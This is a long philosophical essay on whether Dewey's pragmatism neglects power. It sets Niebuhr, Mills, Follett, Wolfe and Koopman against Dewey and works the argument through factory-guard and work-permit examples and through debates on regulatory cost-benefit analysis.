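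Dewey had blamed slow progress on outworn traditions and slogans. Niebuhr replied that the real obstacle was the self-interest of people who benefit from the present arrangement of power, whether or not they know it. He wrote that the physical sciences had freed themselves from a traditionalism based on ignorance, while the social sciences faced one based on the economic interest of the dominant classes. Better education would therefore not be enough, because people easily use reason to serve their prejudices and passions. An educated owner may just find better arguments for what he already wanted.

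Niebuhr also thought that groups behave worse than individuals. One person can love another and put her interests first, whereas institutions, including churches, become selfish to preserve themselves. An owner might visit an injured operator at home and pay her hospital bill, then vote against the guards at a board meeting because he believes he owes it to the shareholders. Niebuhr suspected that Dewey's social conversation could work in small, fairly uniform groups, but doubted that it would in large, divided ones.

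Niebuhr would probably tell the adviser that the owner of the row of presses has already done his own calculations. The firm bears a quarter of the harm and all of the cost, so its refusal is unsurprising. Niebuhr might expect the firm to hire an expert who doubts the adviser's figures, and the owner to believe that expert sincerely. Niebuhr would advise her to organise the workers.

Taken literally, the claim that the powerful never yield to reason is false. Some factory owners fit machine guards at a loss because they know the operators or would be ashamed not to. The claim is much more plausible as advice about what to rely on, because a country with ten thousand factories can't base its safety policy on the hope that every owner will have a conscience and the money to act on it.

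### Dewey's reply

Two years later, in *Intelligence and Power*, Dewey conceded that the economic interest of dominant classes is behind the traditions that hold back social science ("Of course it is"). But he thought Niebuhr had the history of physical science wrong. Dominant interests had also been the main force behind the traditions that physics had to overcome. The new science won not through better arguments alone but because other interests, which were growing stronger, took it up.

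From this he concluded that "Intelligence has no power per se," the statement that matters most for the charge of naivety. He thought it gains power only when it becomes part of what people want and can effectively demand. He added that in any struggle, the dominant interest is never the only one. For him, the practical question was whether the other interests should fight with the help of experimental method or turn their opponents' dogma, propaganda and violence against them.

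Dewey also thought Niebuhr had attributed to him a view of knowledge that Dewey had spent years attacking, in which people first find out the facts and then may or may not act. Dewey held that no amount of fact-finding builds social knowledge unless people are also trying to change the conditions they study. An adviser who sends the owner a study and waits follows the view Dewey rejected. If a union instead got guards installed on three presses for a month and counted jams, injuries and finished parts, it would learn whether the guards trap scrap. Its members would also have worked with the guards, and might start to demand them for the other presses.

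On this view, the effect of an estimate depends on who uses it. The $120,000 figure does not change the owner's decision, but a union can use it to show its members how much they stand to lose. A lawyer can use it as evidence, and it can give an inspector a reason to visit this factory first.

This answers the accusation that Dewey expected reason to win by itself. It explains less well why a group with power should bother with intelligence, since a union can also win with a good slogan and a false rumour. Dewey answered that people who act without education, in the broadest sense, will do things badly and largely have to do them again. For example, a union may strike for a machine guard and win it, then see its own members take it off because it traps scrap. His answer is plausible for machines, where mistakes soon show, but the people who make a mistake in a tax law or a peace treaty may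 have left office before it shows.

Dewey called intelligence a desperate recourse, perhaps the only one that nobody had tried, and did not claim to have proved that it would succeed. He quoted Niebuhr's remark that people can partly realise a religious illusion by resolutely believing in it, and suggested that faith in intelligence might be a better illusion than the usual ones. This makes him less optimistic than Niebuhr supposed, but it is not much evidence that the method works in politics.

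### What would change the firm's decision

If the firm considers only money, it will fit the guards when refusing to would cost it at least another $60,000. A court, a union or an inspector could impose that cost.

| What changes | When the guards pay for the firm | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Only the estimate | Total harm exceeds $400,000 | A revised estimate of $320,000 is too low |
| Liability | The firm compensates more than half of the workers' harm | If it compensates a third, refusing still saves it $20,000 |
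| A union | The expected cost of a strike exceeds $60,000 | A strike costing $100,000 must be more than 60 per cent likely |
| An inspector | The expected fine exceeds $60,000 | With a one-in-five chance of a fine, the fine must exceed $300,000 |

The last three rows support Niebuhr, because none of them requires the owner to change his mind about what he owes the operators. They also support Dewey. A court has to establish that the missing guard caused the injury, an inspector has to know which of many factories to visit, and a union has to know what to ask for. (The arithmetic cannot show whether real inspectors prevent injuries. Randomised inspections are better evidence on that.)

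Force without a good estimate can also make things worse. Suppose the guards would prevent only $80,000 of harm, of which the firm bears $20,000. Buying them would then cost the firm $80,000 more than it saves. A union that can credibly threaten a loss of $100,000 will get them anyway, leaving the two sides together $20,000 worse off. The workers may still prefer that result, and they may have a right to it. But the size of a union's threat depends on how many members will walk out and how full the order book is, so it can't be used to judge whether a guard is worth buying. Workers need power for the reasons Niebuhr gives, but they also need something like Dewey's inquiry to decide what to use it for.

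### Mills and the people who only listen

In his doctoral thesis, published after his death as *Sociology and Pragmatism*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills objected that Dewey pictured thinking as an organism's way of dealing with an obstacle in its surroundings. Applied to society, this picture makes a problem look like an obstacle that everybody faces together, and it hides divisions of power. In the factory, 400 parts a shift may be a problem for the operators and a solution for the owner.

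Mills added an account of how discussion can fail. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he contrasted a public, where nearly as many people express opinions as receive them, with a mass, where a few speak and the rest listen. He thought the United States had moved a long way towards being a mass, while small groups at the top of business, the military and government made the major decisions. A factory meeting can resemble a mass on a small scale. If the manager calls all 300 employees to a discussion of safety, shows slides for fifty minutes and takes two questions, almost none of them will have taken part.

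This goes further than Niebuhr's objection. Niebuhr's owner hears the workers' case and rejects it, while Mills describes people who have no way of putting a case at all. Part of the answer is in Dewey's reply to Niebuhr, where he counted finance, newspapers, publicity agents and propaganda among the powers. He warned that it is easy to overestimate persuasion and conference in the existing economic system, and said that people first need to know how power is distributed. He was therefore not blind to what Mills described. But he listed these powers without studying who held them or how the others might get a hearing, and Mills did much more of that work. (Whether such remarks amount to a concept of power is a further question.)

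Mills's own career makes it hard to use him against pragmatism as a whole. Dunn (2018), in *Toward a Pragmatist Sociology*, presents him as Dewey's heir, who adopted Dewey's conviction that social science should help solve human problems. Mills wanted sociologists to connect personal troubles with public issues. An operator who loses a finger has a personal trouble, and a law that lets firms leave most of the cost with their workers is a public issue. If inquiry starts from real problems, it naturally includes studying who decides. Mills's objection therefore still holds as a criticism of what Dewey left undone.

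The philosopher Cornel West also asks who conducts the inquiry. In *The American Evasion of Philosophy*, he credits Dewey with putting political systems and economic institutions, which his predecessors had neglected, at the centre of pragmatism. But West thinks Marx saw more clearly how industrial capitalism denied most people freedom and a share in government. He says that Marx wrote in solidarity with the industrial working class, whereas Dewey wrote from the position of reforming professionals who sympathised with workers and had some influence among them. According to Meinhart, West also believes that Dewey gave too much authority to powerful people trained in social intelligence.

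Safety advisers are often in the position West describes. An adviser may side with the operators while the owner pays her salary. If she proposes a year of joint study before anyone decides about the guards, she means well and risks nothing, while the operators spend that year reaching under the dies. The operators then have reason to ask who chose the timetable and to want the guards on during the study, even though her social position does not make her estimate wrong.

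The criticisms also fit some periods of Dewey's life better than others. In 1917 he trusted those in power more than he did later. Festenstein, in *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy*, finds that Dewey's gloomy view of stratified capitalist societies and their conflictual politics shaped how he thought about political action. Livingston and Quish, in *John Dewey's Experiments in Democratic Socialism*, quote him writing in 1935 that any liberalism which was not also radical was "irrelevant and doomed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes him as a prominent left-wing critic of Roosevelt's New Deal who also opposed Soviet communism.

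### Strikes, sabotage and what they leave behind

Political theorists often treat Dewey as an early advocate of deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle public questions by reasoning together. Livingston (2017) challenges this view in *Between Means and Ends* by reading Dewey in the context of the history of American labour disputes. Livingston argues that Dewey defended coercion as a democratic means to democratic ends in his writings on strikes, direct action and class struggle. If Livingston is right, the best-known pragmatist did not expect discussion to settle conflicts of interest.

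Dewey then needs a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable coercion. Livingston finds it in the interdependence of means and ends. Whether or not a means achieves its end, it changes the people who use it and what they can do next. This interdependence supports both a defence of coercive tactics and a criticism of violence based on its consequences.

Suppose the union can cost the firm $100,000 by striking, wrecking a press or threatening the owner's family. The financial loss is the same in each case, but a Deweyan would also ask what state the factory will be in afterwards. A strike requires the members to meet, argue and keep to a decision, and it may leave a committee that can reopen the matter if the new guards trap scrap. Sabotage may lead the firm to put cameras over every machine, and the damaged press may injure someone. After threats, the owner will probably remove the guards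 as soon as he feels safe, and nobody will tell him frankly about a fault again.

This test has two difficulties. First, many people think it is wrong to threaten a family even if the threat works and has no bad effects, so for them an argument from consequences gives the wrong reason. The second, raised by Bourne, is that Dewey applied a test of consequences to the war and got the answer wrong. A cautious pragmatist could limit the harm from such mistakes by preferring coercion that people can call off, such as a strike, to coercion they cannot undo, such as setting a fire.

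*Domination and Disobedience*, a defence of coercive protest in democracies, reaches a similar position from republican political theory, which is concerned with freedom from domination. It argues that social power and material interests distort the conditions for fair deliberation, and that liberals commonly neglect this when they object that coercion in a democratic state conflicts with majority rule and mutual respect. Coercion can therefore stand in for political rights that people lack in practice. The operators, for example, can vote in national elections but not on the number of parts per shift. This argument doesn't justify coercion by everyone who loses a dispute, and the owner could abuse it by presenting himself as the victim of a hostile inspector. Somebody would have to check whether the people using coercion lacked another way to be heard.

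### A firm that would rather not know

So far the owner has read the study, but he may have a good reason never to commission one. Suppose that without a study the courts make the firm compensate a third of the workers' harm, because most of them cannot prove what caused their injuries. Leaving the presses unguarded then costs the firm $80,000, with $40,000 in its own losses and $40,000 in compensation. With a good study, the workers could prove their case more often and recover two-thirds of their losses. Unguarded presses would then cost the firm $120,000, so it would buy the guards for $100,000.

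The study would therefore make the firm $20,000 worse off, even if somebody else paid for it. The workers would be $80,000 better off, since they would avoid the uncompensated part of their injuries. The firm profits from not knowing what the study would show, so an adviser who offers to do it for free has misunderstood the problem. In his reply to Niebuhr, Dewey named dominant economic interests as the chief cause of the failure to use intelligence in controlling social change, which fits this case closely.

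The workers can start keeping their own log of jams, near misses and injuries without the firm's help, though this takes some courage. A legislature can require firms to measure and publish what happens at their machines. When records are missing, a court can presume that they would have supported the injured worker. In the example, a presumption that led to full compensation would raise the cost of bare presses to $160,000. The firm would then gain from keeping good records if they showed that its machines caused less harm than the court would otherwise assume.

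A pragmatist has a particular reason to prefer coercion that makes the firm disclose its records. It leaves open whether the guards are worth fitting, and the answer could still favour the firm. Ordering the firm to fit one particular guard would settle the question before anyone had examined the records. If someone could lose a hand during the delay, though, the workers may reasonably demand a temporary guard first and the records afterwards.

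All these measures need someone with enough power to impose them. Dewey looked for strong interests already active in society and asked how they could use intelligence. His answer suits a factory with a union, or a country where injured workers can influence an election. It offers much less to agency workers who spend six weeks on the night shift, hardly know one another and can lose their jobs by telephone. Niebuhr's advice to meet power with power does not help them much either, because they have very little power. They depend on someone else, perhaps a permanent colleague or an inspector, to take up their case before they can demand it.

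## Whether pragmatism has a theory of power

In his reply to Niebuhr, Dewey acknowledged that financiers, newspapers and publicity agents had power. Some of his critics think this is not enough, because a person can know that a factory owner is powerful and still fail to recognise domination when nobody gives an order or makes a threat. Niebuhr and Mills mainly doubted that discussion could settle conflicts of interest, whereas these critics argue that pragmatists lack the concepts to see some of those conflicts at all.

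*Does Pragmatism Have A Theory of Power?* (Wolfe, 2012) collects several versions of the criticism that pragmatism neglects power. The historian John Diggins rebuked Dewey in *The Promise of Pragmatism* (1994) for refusing to discuss power and for seeing it as an aberration. The social theorist Hans Joas wrote in 1998 that the many critics who say pragmatism needs a theory of power may be right, and his view carries more weight because he is a prominent pragmatist himself.

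In *Dewey, Habermas and Deliberation*, Caspary answers such critics by pointing to Dewey's explicit references to entrenched power. This is a weak reply to Joas, since a list of powerful groups doesn't explain how their power works or when it is wrong. In *American Power*, Pratt (2011) defends pragmatism but accepts that its classical authors said little directly about power. He also reports the complaint that their ideas are not critical enough to explain the systematic oppression of women and people of colour.

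### A right to refuse

To compare the replies, suppose a chemical plant hires a small firm to clean the inside of a storage tank. The plant uses a permit-to-work system, under which nobody may start a dangerous job until the people responsible have checked the conditions and signed a form. The plant's supervisor signs to confirm that his staff have closed the pipes and tested the air, and the contractor who owns the cleaning firm signs to accept the conditions. A sentence above her signature says that she may refuse any job she considers unsafe.

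One Friday afternoon the air test is five hours old, and the technician who does the tests has gone home. The contractor wants a new test, but she would have to come back on Monday for it. She signs the permit, and her crew cleans the tank without harm. The plant provides most of her firm's income, and in March its manager will decide whether to renew her contract. He has never mentioned the contract in connection with a permit. In three years she has signed all 240 permits the plant has offered her.

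Dahl's measure of power is hard to apply here because the manager did nothing. We would expect a record of 240 signatures and no refusals if the plant were very safe, but also if the contractor were not in a position to refuse.

### Power as habit

In "Reconstructing Dewey on Power" (2009), Roudy Hildreth replied to the critics that Dewey's main concepts already contain an idea of power. According to Wolfe, Hildreth starts with the familiar view of power as a capacity, the probability that someone will impose her will against resistance. He then adds social customs and habits, and makes the capacity depend on the whole field of experience in which people act.

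In Dewey's sense, a habit joins a person's disposition to the things around her. Wolfe quotes a passage about how children learn to behave. When someone draws a chair up to a table, the child takes it as a sign to sit, and when someone holds out a right hand, the child holds out his own. Dewey called such habits of using things "the deepest and most pervasive mode of social control". He also thought that each experience slightly changes the person who goes into the next one.

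The contractor may have hesitated over her first few permits. Each time, the supervisor held out a pen while her crew waited with their equipment, and she now treats the pen as the child treats the chair. The supervisor, who has never seen a refusal, has also learned to book the crew's next job for the same afternoon, which makes refusing harder. This explains why she might keep signing even if the manager would welcome a refusal.

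The older idea of power as capacity accounts for the money at stake. If one refusal raises the contractor's chance of losing a $300,000 contract from 10 to 20 per cent, it costs her $30,000 on average, while the plant loses perhaps a day. But the manager may have no wish about Friday's air test, so it is odd to say he is imposing his will. Habit, by contrast, explains too much. It accounts equally well for the contractor putting on her helmet every morning, so it gives no reason to worry about the signature but not the helmet.

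### Power as joint activity

Hildreth reads Dewey's idea of power as consistent with Dahl's. Wolfe thinks Dewey offers something less familiar, and he explains it with three terms from *Knowing and the Known* (1949), which Dewey wrote with Arthur Bentley. In self-action, a thing acts from its own nature, as when a political scientist treats the state as an agent because of what the state essentially is. In interaction, separate things act on one another. In transaction, the parties are aspects of one continuing activity, and none is its independent, final cause.

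Wolfe says that Dahl and Lukes both describe power as interaction. He places power mainly in transactions, the patterns of joint activity that people keep going because they share an understanding of how the activity works. In one of his examples, a player in a game can score a goal only because everyone on the field treats a ball across the line as a goal, and the same understanding controls what all of them do next.

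The three terms give three descriptions of Friday's signature. A manager who thinks in terms of self-action would say that the contractor is the kind of person who cuts corners. Someone who thinks in terms of interaction would point out that the plant has money and the contractor needs it. On the transactional view, the plant, the contractor and the form belong to one practice, in which she is expected to sign and a refusal would stop everything.

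Earlier, in *Power*, Wolfe (2002) distinguished direct power, which works through cause and effect between separate parties, from indirect power, which works through joint activity. He wanted to explain why governments can become more effective when they delegate. He argued that theories that equate more power with more intensive rule cannot explain this. On his account, a government that withdraws direct control may gain indirect control.

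Applied to the tank, this is probably Wolfe's most useful idea. By giving the contractor a right to refuse, the plant has handed her part of the checking. It needs fewer inspectors, and if somebody collapses in the tank, her signature is on the form. The plant has given up a decision and may have gained both cheaper supervision and a defence in court. (Foucauldian safety researchers describe workers who monitor themselves in much the same way.)

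Wolfe also suggests that we can see how control is distributed by asking which interests a custom includes, where people can take the initiative, and what standard settles a question. At the plant, the custom of finishing on Friday suits the manager. The contractor can say no, but she can't propose another timetable. The supervisor considers the matter closed when the manager and the contractor have both signed, whether or not the air is safe.

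Wolfe's account of direct power fits the case less well. He says that force, authority and organisation dominate when the usual processes of joint activity break down, or when people never established them. But on Friday the contractor's need for the plant's money affected her decision while the permit system was working normally. If unequal resources matter only when cooperation fails, Diggins was partly right that Deweyans see power as an aberration. Wolfe can answer that power is present in all joint activity and that only its direct forms are exceptional. In a business relationship, though, direct power and this more general kind seem to occur together most of the time.

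### Power-with and power-over

Pratt turns to Mary Parker Follett, a pragmatist who did write directly about power. She set out her ideas in *The New State* (1918) and *Creative Experience* (1924). She thought people change one another by meeting: "I never react to you but to you-plus-me." When the contractor asks about the air test, the supervisor already expects her to sign, partly because of how she has behaved before. She, in turn, has learned to expect the supervisor's impatience.

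If people's desires change as they deal with one another, a conflict can produce an aim that neither side started with. Follett called this integration. The supervisor wants a clean tank by Monday, and the contractor wants a fresh test. If the plant lends the contractor a gas meter and trains one of her crew to use it, both get what they wanted and gain some power-with. Follett wrote that when two people decide on a course of action and carry it out, neither has power over the other, but together they have power over themselves.

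Power-over comes from outside the shared situation and denies people this self-control. Pratt proposes criticising institutions by testing whether their practices undercut people's ability to govern themselves. The permit system does badly on this test because the sentence above the signature gives the contractor a decision, but her dependence on the plant takes most of it away. It is therefore easier to say what is wrong with the arrangement using Pratt's version of Follett than using Hildreth's idea of habit or Wolfe's idea of joint activity.

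Pratt admits that acting through power-with also exerts power over others, since any action can obstruct other people's plans or change what they want. The supervisor and the contractor might agree about the gas meter without asking the two cleaners who will climb into the tank. Integration may also be unavailable. If the plant needs only one cleaning firm and a rival is willing to sign anything, the contractor can still lose the work to the rival even if the plant lends it a meter. Follett thought that people had to unite their interests rather than expect them to coincide, but a contractor cannot do this alone if the manager is satisfied with things as they are.

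### Dewey joined to Foucault

None of this helps if nobody notices a problem. Nothing at the plant seems unsettled enough to start an inquiry of Dewey's kind. Every tank is clean, every permit has two signatures, and nobody has been hurt. Koopman (2011), in *Genealogical Pragmatism*, thinks this is a gap in Dewey's method, because Dewey never directly explained where problems come from and was too eager to begin fixing them. An injustice can go on for years without the victim or the person responsible recognising it, and unequal power can stop people from suspecting that anything is wrong.

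Koopman would therefore use Foucault to raise problems and Dewey to fix them. Foucault's method, genealogy, is to trace the history of how people came to take a present practice for granted. Foucault said that his point was "not that everything is bad, but that everything is dangerous", so the purpose of a genealogy is not to denounce the practice.

At the plant, a genealogist would look for old versions of the permit. She might find that the right to refuse first appeared after a contractor died and his widow sued, and that the plant's lawyers wrote the sentence. A rule with a shabby origin can still protect people, but this history would raise the question of what the sentence is for, which nobody at the plant was asking. As Koopman stresses, such a history also shows how people put the practice together, and therefore what others might change. The plant could then try a different arrangement,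 as Dewey recommended.

Genealogy is slow, and it provides no way to choose which of a plant's fifty forms deserves a history. Even if everything is dangerous, a manager has to decide where to start. Koopman accepts that genealogy does not supply a remedy by itself, which is why he wants to combine it with pragmatism.

Pratt, responding to a suggestion in Koopman's 2009 book, objects to the partnership on two grounds. First, pragmatists judge a change by whether it helps people and communities grow, which roughly means gaining new experiences and connections. But in Foucault's history of sexuality, promoting life and growth is itself part of a system of control, so pragmatists who accept Foucault's theory lose their standard for telling better arrangements from worse ones. Second, if power produces people's desires, the contractor's wish to refuse is as much a product of the system as her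 habit of signing, and it is unclear how she could act for aims of her own.

Pratt supports this with the history of Native Americans. Governments removed them from their land and sent their children to boarding schools to force them to assimilate. He argues that this was a particular kind of oppression, the loss of self-government. That description makes sense only if these peoples governed themselves before, and apart from, the system that displaced them.

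This is a strong argument against adopting Foucault's whole theory of power, but a weaker one against Koopman's later proposal, which borrows a method and leaves aside any deep theory of what people are. A researcher can investigate who wrote the permit without believing that the contractor is merely an effect of it. Pratt concedes that neither side has a general proof about agency and that the dispute has to proceed case by case. He thinks agency appears when someone faces a choice that the demands of power do not settle. The contractor's hesitation over the old air test may be such a moment, even though she signed.

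### Dewey's lectures in China

In 1919 Dewey lectured in China on social and political philosophy. Scholars believed his manuscript was lost until it appeared in a journal issue, which Frega and Gronda present in *Introduction* as its first publication. Frega (2015) argues in *John Dewey's social philosophy* that the absence of the original text had severely hampered understanding of Dewey's social thought. The lectures discuss domination at length, so they bear on the charge that pragmatism is naive about power.

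In *Lectures in Social and Political Philosophy*, Dewey argued that social conflicts are really between groups, not between the individual and society. One interest, such as the church, the family, the state or business, grows faster than the others and "lords it over" them. The dominant group has custom on its side, so its selfishness passes for law and order. When members of the suppressed group object, they appear to be the selfish ones. Dewey's example was the women's movement, whose opponents saw it as an attack on society by a few ill-natured and disappointed women.

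He distinguished three stages in such a movement. In the first, members of the suppressed group are unaware of their position or accept it as part of the natural order. In the second, changing conditions make them feel they have powers they cannot use, and they revolt, usually in the name of individual rights. In the third, they claim the chance to do something that society needs. He thought women reached the second stage after industry took work out of the household and better education gave them abilities they had no way to use. He found the same sequence in the histories of science and of labour.

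The contractor is at the first stage if she thinks signing is just what contractors do. Suppose she takes a job for a second client, whose manager thanks people for refusing unsafe work. She may come to resent the first plant and insist on her rights, and its supervisor may start calling her difficult. At the third stage, contractors might argue that the plant needs their refusals because they see the inside of the tank and the supervisor doesn't.

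The lectures partly answer Koopman. Dewey traced social problems to the uneven growth of groups, and he saw that "when slavery is most complete" nobody thinks of protesting. This comes close to the question Lukes later asked about power over people's desires. But Dewey described how awareness arises, through changes such as new industries, without saying how anyone could bring it about. A contractor with only one client might wait a long time for such a change, and Koopman's kind of history could help her sooner.

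Dewey also proposed a test by which an institution is better the more freely communication passes in every direction, and worse if it flows from superior to inferior but is blocked in the other direction. At the plant, the contractor receives instructions every day and has never sent back a refusal. In another lecture, Dewey warned that unchecked power inevitably corrupts the people who hold it, however wise and good they were at the start. The manager who can drop a contractor in March without giving a reason has some unchecked power.

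Recent readers have made large claims for the lectures. *Agonistic Recognition, Intersections and the Ambivalence of Family Bonds* calls them a manifesto for critical theory, the tradition of social criticism from Marx through Horkheimer and Adorno to Axel Honneth. It also credits Dewey with the idea that groups struggle for public recognition. *Conflitto, interessi, bisogni* compares the two versions of the text and uses them to develop a Deweyan approach to hegemony, roughly the process by which a dominant group's outlook becomes common sense for everyone. Girometti (2026), in *John Dewey and China*, returns to the rediscovered notes and the debate about them.

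But Dewey also told his audience that "the innovator has a case to prove", and that she should present her proposal as a hypothesis about the welfare of the whole community. The contractor would then have to show that her refusals benefit the plant, while the manager could leave things as they are without proving anything. Someone with a theory of dominant groups ought to question who carries the burden of proof, but here Dewey left it with the weaker side.

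### A theory built from hints

Joas could accept everything so far and still say that pragmatism needed a theory of power, because its defenders had to build one. Hildreth and Wolfe both studied Dewey, but one found a richer version of Dahl's idea and the other found an alternative to it. Wolfe grants that Dewey did not discuss how human activity distributes control. Reading that children learn to sit when someone draws up a chair is unlikely to prompt a safety manager to check when a contract expires.

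The best reply to this is Follett's work. She coined the terms power-over and power-with, and said plainly that she wanted power-with. Her theory needs little reconstruction, though it still has to be applied. For other pragmatists, defenders can say that a practitioner would use the finished theory, not the scattered remarks it was built from. Pragmatists should then judge that theory by whether it leads a practitioner to check something she would otherwise have missed.

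| Idea | What a safety manager might check | What she might change |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Whether supervisors book the next job before the contractor has signed | Leave time after each permit for a refusal |
| Joint activity | Who benefits when contractors take over a check | Keep responsibility for the air test with the plant |
| Power-with | Whether contractors can propose conditions | Plan jobs together and lend out gas meters |
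| History of the form | Who wrote the right to refuse, and after what event | Rewrite it with the people who sign it |
| Dominant groups | What happened to the last contractor who complained | Let someone other than the manager decide renewals |

These checks differ, and all of them can be carried out, so the theories can guide somebody. But a reader can use any of the checks without accepting Dewey's philosophy. An economist would have found the central problem faster by asking how much of the firm's income came from one customer.

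### When cooperation runs smoothly

An account centred on cooperation may also describe domination accurately without marking it as wrong. Wolfe says power works more efficiently when people coordinate their own actions, with little need for outside force. The permit system does very well by that standard, with 240 jobs and no threats. Wolfe adds that questions of value and justice are crucial, and quotes Dewey's warning that intelligence remains partial when communication is "confined to class, party, professional group". A Deweyan would therefore ask which values the system serves. The manager could reply that it serves the value of finishing on time, and the idea of a transaction does not show that he is mistaken.

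Dewey's defence of strikes, which Livingston emphasises, does not solve this, because it concerns what people may do about domination once they have recognised it. A cleaning firm with one large client is also badly placed to strike.

Follett comes closer, because she treats power-over as an obstacle to self-government. But if every action exerts some power over others, her followers have to say which kinds are objectionable. The plant has power over the contractor when it requires helmets, but hardly anyone would call that domination. This may be because the contractor can dispute the rule without risking her contract. Dewey's test of communication and his warning about unchecked power similarly suggest that power is wrong when the people under it cannot safely answer back and its holders need not account for it.

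A critic can still ask why people ought to be able to answer back. Dewey argues from consequences: one-way communication makes institutions rigid, wastes the abilities of the people below and corrupts the people above. Someone who believes in rights will find this incomplete, because they think the plant wrongs the contractor if it makes her choose between her crew's safety and her livelihood, even if nobody's abilities go to waste. Pragmatists can't completely satisfy this critic, but they can point out that a believer in rights also needs to know whether the contractor was really free to refuse, and that this can be investigated.

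The plant could pick half of its contractors at random and guarantee their contracts for two years. If they began to refuse 5% of jobs while the others still refused none, and independent engineers found most of the refusals justified, it would look as though the contractors had kept quiet before because they depended on the plant for work. If nobody refused a job, the plant might be as safe as its records suggest, or two years might be too short to break a habit of signing that took three years to form.

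## Pragmatism in regulation, environmental policy and AI governance

Some self-described pragmatists have proposed ways to set rules for factories, rivers and computer systems. These proposals are another test of whether pragmatism is naive about power, because they may or may not specify who sets the rules, who checks them and who can change them.

### Against a single test

In the 1960s and 1970s the US Congress passed many laws to protect health, safety and the environment. Critics later attacked the resulting regulation as excessive and irrational. Many wanted to base it on cost-benefit analysis, which means putting a price on everything a rule would achieve and comparing the total with the rule's cost. The law professors Shapiro and Glicksman thought the defenders of these laws lacked a unifying theory, and offered them philosophical pragmatism in *Risk Regulation at Risk* (2003).

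In his 2004 review of the book, William Bradley sets out several of their objections to cost-benefit analysis. Many benefits of regulation are hard to quantify. Analysts often value protection by what people would pay for it, but workers in dangerous jobs tend to earn too little to pay much. The result also depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce the value of future benefits, which can vary from 2 to 12 per cent.

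Suppose a plating works discharges nickel into a river, and a $200,000 filter would prevent $1 million of harm thirty years from now. Discounted at 2 per cent a year, that benefit is worth about $552,000 today, which is more than the filter costs. At 12 per cent it is worth about $33,000, which is less. The decision would therefore depend on who chose the discount rate, even if the owner and the people downstream agreed on every fact about nickel.

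Shapiro and Glicksman also object that economic models of risk give "the upper hand to economic analysts" and discourage other kinds of input. This argument about power is central to their pragmatist book's case. An angler who has watched the trout disappear has little to contribute to a meeting about discount rates, just as the deckhand has nothing to enter on the general risk form. In *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Shapiro and Schroeder (2008) contrast today's practice with the political scientist Harold Lasswell's hope for "the policy sciences of democracy". They say policy analysts now typically work within a single discipline tied to economics and regard the separation of research from value judgments as a virtue.

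The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore write in *Retaking Rationality* that consumer groups, unions and environmentalists distrust cost-benefit analysis mostly because they associate it with the White House office that reviews regulations. Under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, they write, that office was where good regulations "went to die" (the passage is quoted in a review by the law professor Daniel Farber). If Revesz and Livermore are right, a different office might use the same method without arousing distrust.

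Shapiro and Glicksman prefer the approach Congress had already mostly taken. Rechtschaffen (2004), in *Promoting Pragmatic Risk Regulation*, explains that these laws value human life and the environment independently of economic measurement but still treat cost as important. The aim is "the maximum level of protection consistent with reasonable cost". If the $200,000 filter had measurable benefits of only $150,000, a strict cost-benefit test would reject it. An official following Shapiro and Glicksman could still require it if the works could reasonably afford it, but would probably not demand a $3 million system that put the works out of business. The official then has to decide what "reasonable" means, so some power passes from the economist to the official.

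### Correcting a rule later

Officials have limited time, money and knowledge, so they seldom get a rule right the first time. Critics of regulation had persuaded Congress and the White House to demand more analysis before an agency issues a rule. Shapiro and Glicksman would instead let agencies correct rules more afterwards, through "back-end adjustments" such as deadline extensions, waivers, negotiated changes, experimental programmes, discretion in enforcement and periodic reviews. For example, if a plating works needs eighteen months to install a filter and the rule allows twelve, the agency could extend the deadline and require a temporary settling pond.

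They recognised the danger that firms would exploit this. Rechtschaffen reports that they warned that too much discretion can weaken protection, invite favouritism and let agencies decide without the public. They therefore want the law to state the criteria for adjustments, agencies to give written reasons, and courts to be able to review the decisions. They also want the public to have opportunities to take part comparable to those it had when the agency made the original rule. They accept that nobody can rule out capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, but think these measures would make it less likely.

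Glicksman and Shapiro's follow-up, *Improving Regulation Through Incremental Adjustment* (2005), examined extensions and waivers under five federal laws. They found that these adjustments were generally consistent with the laws' cautious purpose, because a firm that received one still had to do the best it could to protect people and the environment. They were less confident that the public would take part effectively, and recommended electronic reading rooms and annual reports on the adjustments each agency had made.

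Rechtschaffen doubts that such safeguards would work well for enforcement. A study of one Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) region found that officials took no formal action in 40 per cent of cases where a facility had exceeded its water pollution limits, and sent warning letters in another 40 per cent. Few outsiders see these decisions. A national environmental group can follow the drafting of one rule in Washington, but not thousands of telephone calls to individual plants. Local groups may care more about a particular plant, but many lack the money or expertise to take part. Rechtschaffen finds expertise especially scarce in low-income communities of colour, which have a disproportionate share of polluting facilities.

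The incentives are also unequal. Suppose a waiver saves the plating works $300,000 and costs 3,000 people downstream $200 each. Together they lose twice what the works gains, but only the works has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) call decisions that lift or limit a legal obligation "unrules". They say that unrules can make the law more efficient, but that too much discretion to create them can give business undue influence.

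Discretion does not always favour firms, though. In the late 1970s, the federal offices that regulated surface mining in the eastern United States enforced the rules strictly, while the western offices were more conciliatory. According to a study that Rechtschaffen cites, the eastern officials had reason to be tougher because they faced more resistance from mining firms, a history of weak state regulation and worries about corruption. Another study found that informal bargaining between inspectors and firms controlled water pollution in Britain very well.

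A back-end adjustment can in principle tighten a rule as well as loosen it, but waivers and extensions both begin with a firm's request. An agency could partly correct this imbalance by letting people downstream apply for stricter limits through the same procedure that firms use to request looser ones, although these applicants would still need help.

Bradley thought the book might be "too pragmatic in that it seems to evade a political dimension", and he found no real description of a public in it. The first complaint is too strong, given how much attention the book pays to favouritism and capture. But it sometimes proposes administrative remedies for political problems. Bradley reports that it blames Congress for underfunding the agencies and proposes smaller, adjustable decisions as a way to cope. An agency with too few inspectors may well need to work this way, but doing so does nothing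 about the people who keep its budget small.

### Act, monitor, revise

Environmental pragmatism began in the 1990s out of impatience with philosophers' years of argument over whether nature has value of its own or only for human beings. Andrew Light and Eric Katz complained in 1996 that such debates seemed to have no real impact on scientists, activists or policy-makers. In *Reconstructing Environmental Pragmatism* (2024), Honnacker describes how environmental pragmatists replaced the search for one correct theory with a search for policies that people with different theories could support. Bryan Norton's convergence hypothesis gave them a reason to expect that such policies existed. In *Pragmatist Ethics and Climate Change* (2020), Fesmire continues this work, drawing on Norton and Dewey and on Light's writing about climate diplomacy. He criticises "moral fundamentalist" habits, roughly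 the assumption that only one's own way of describing a moral problem can be right.

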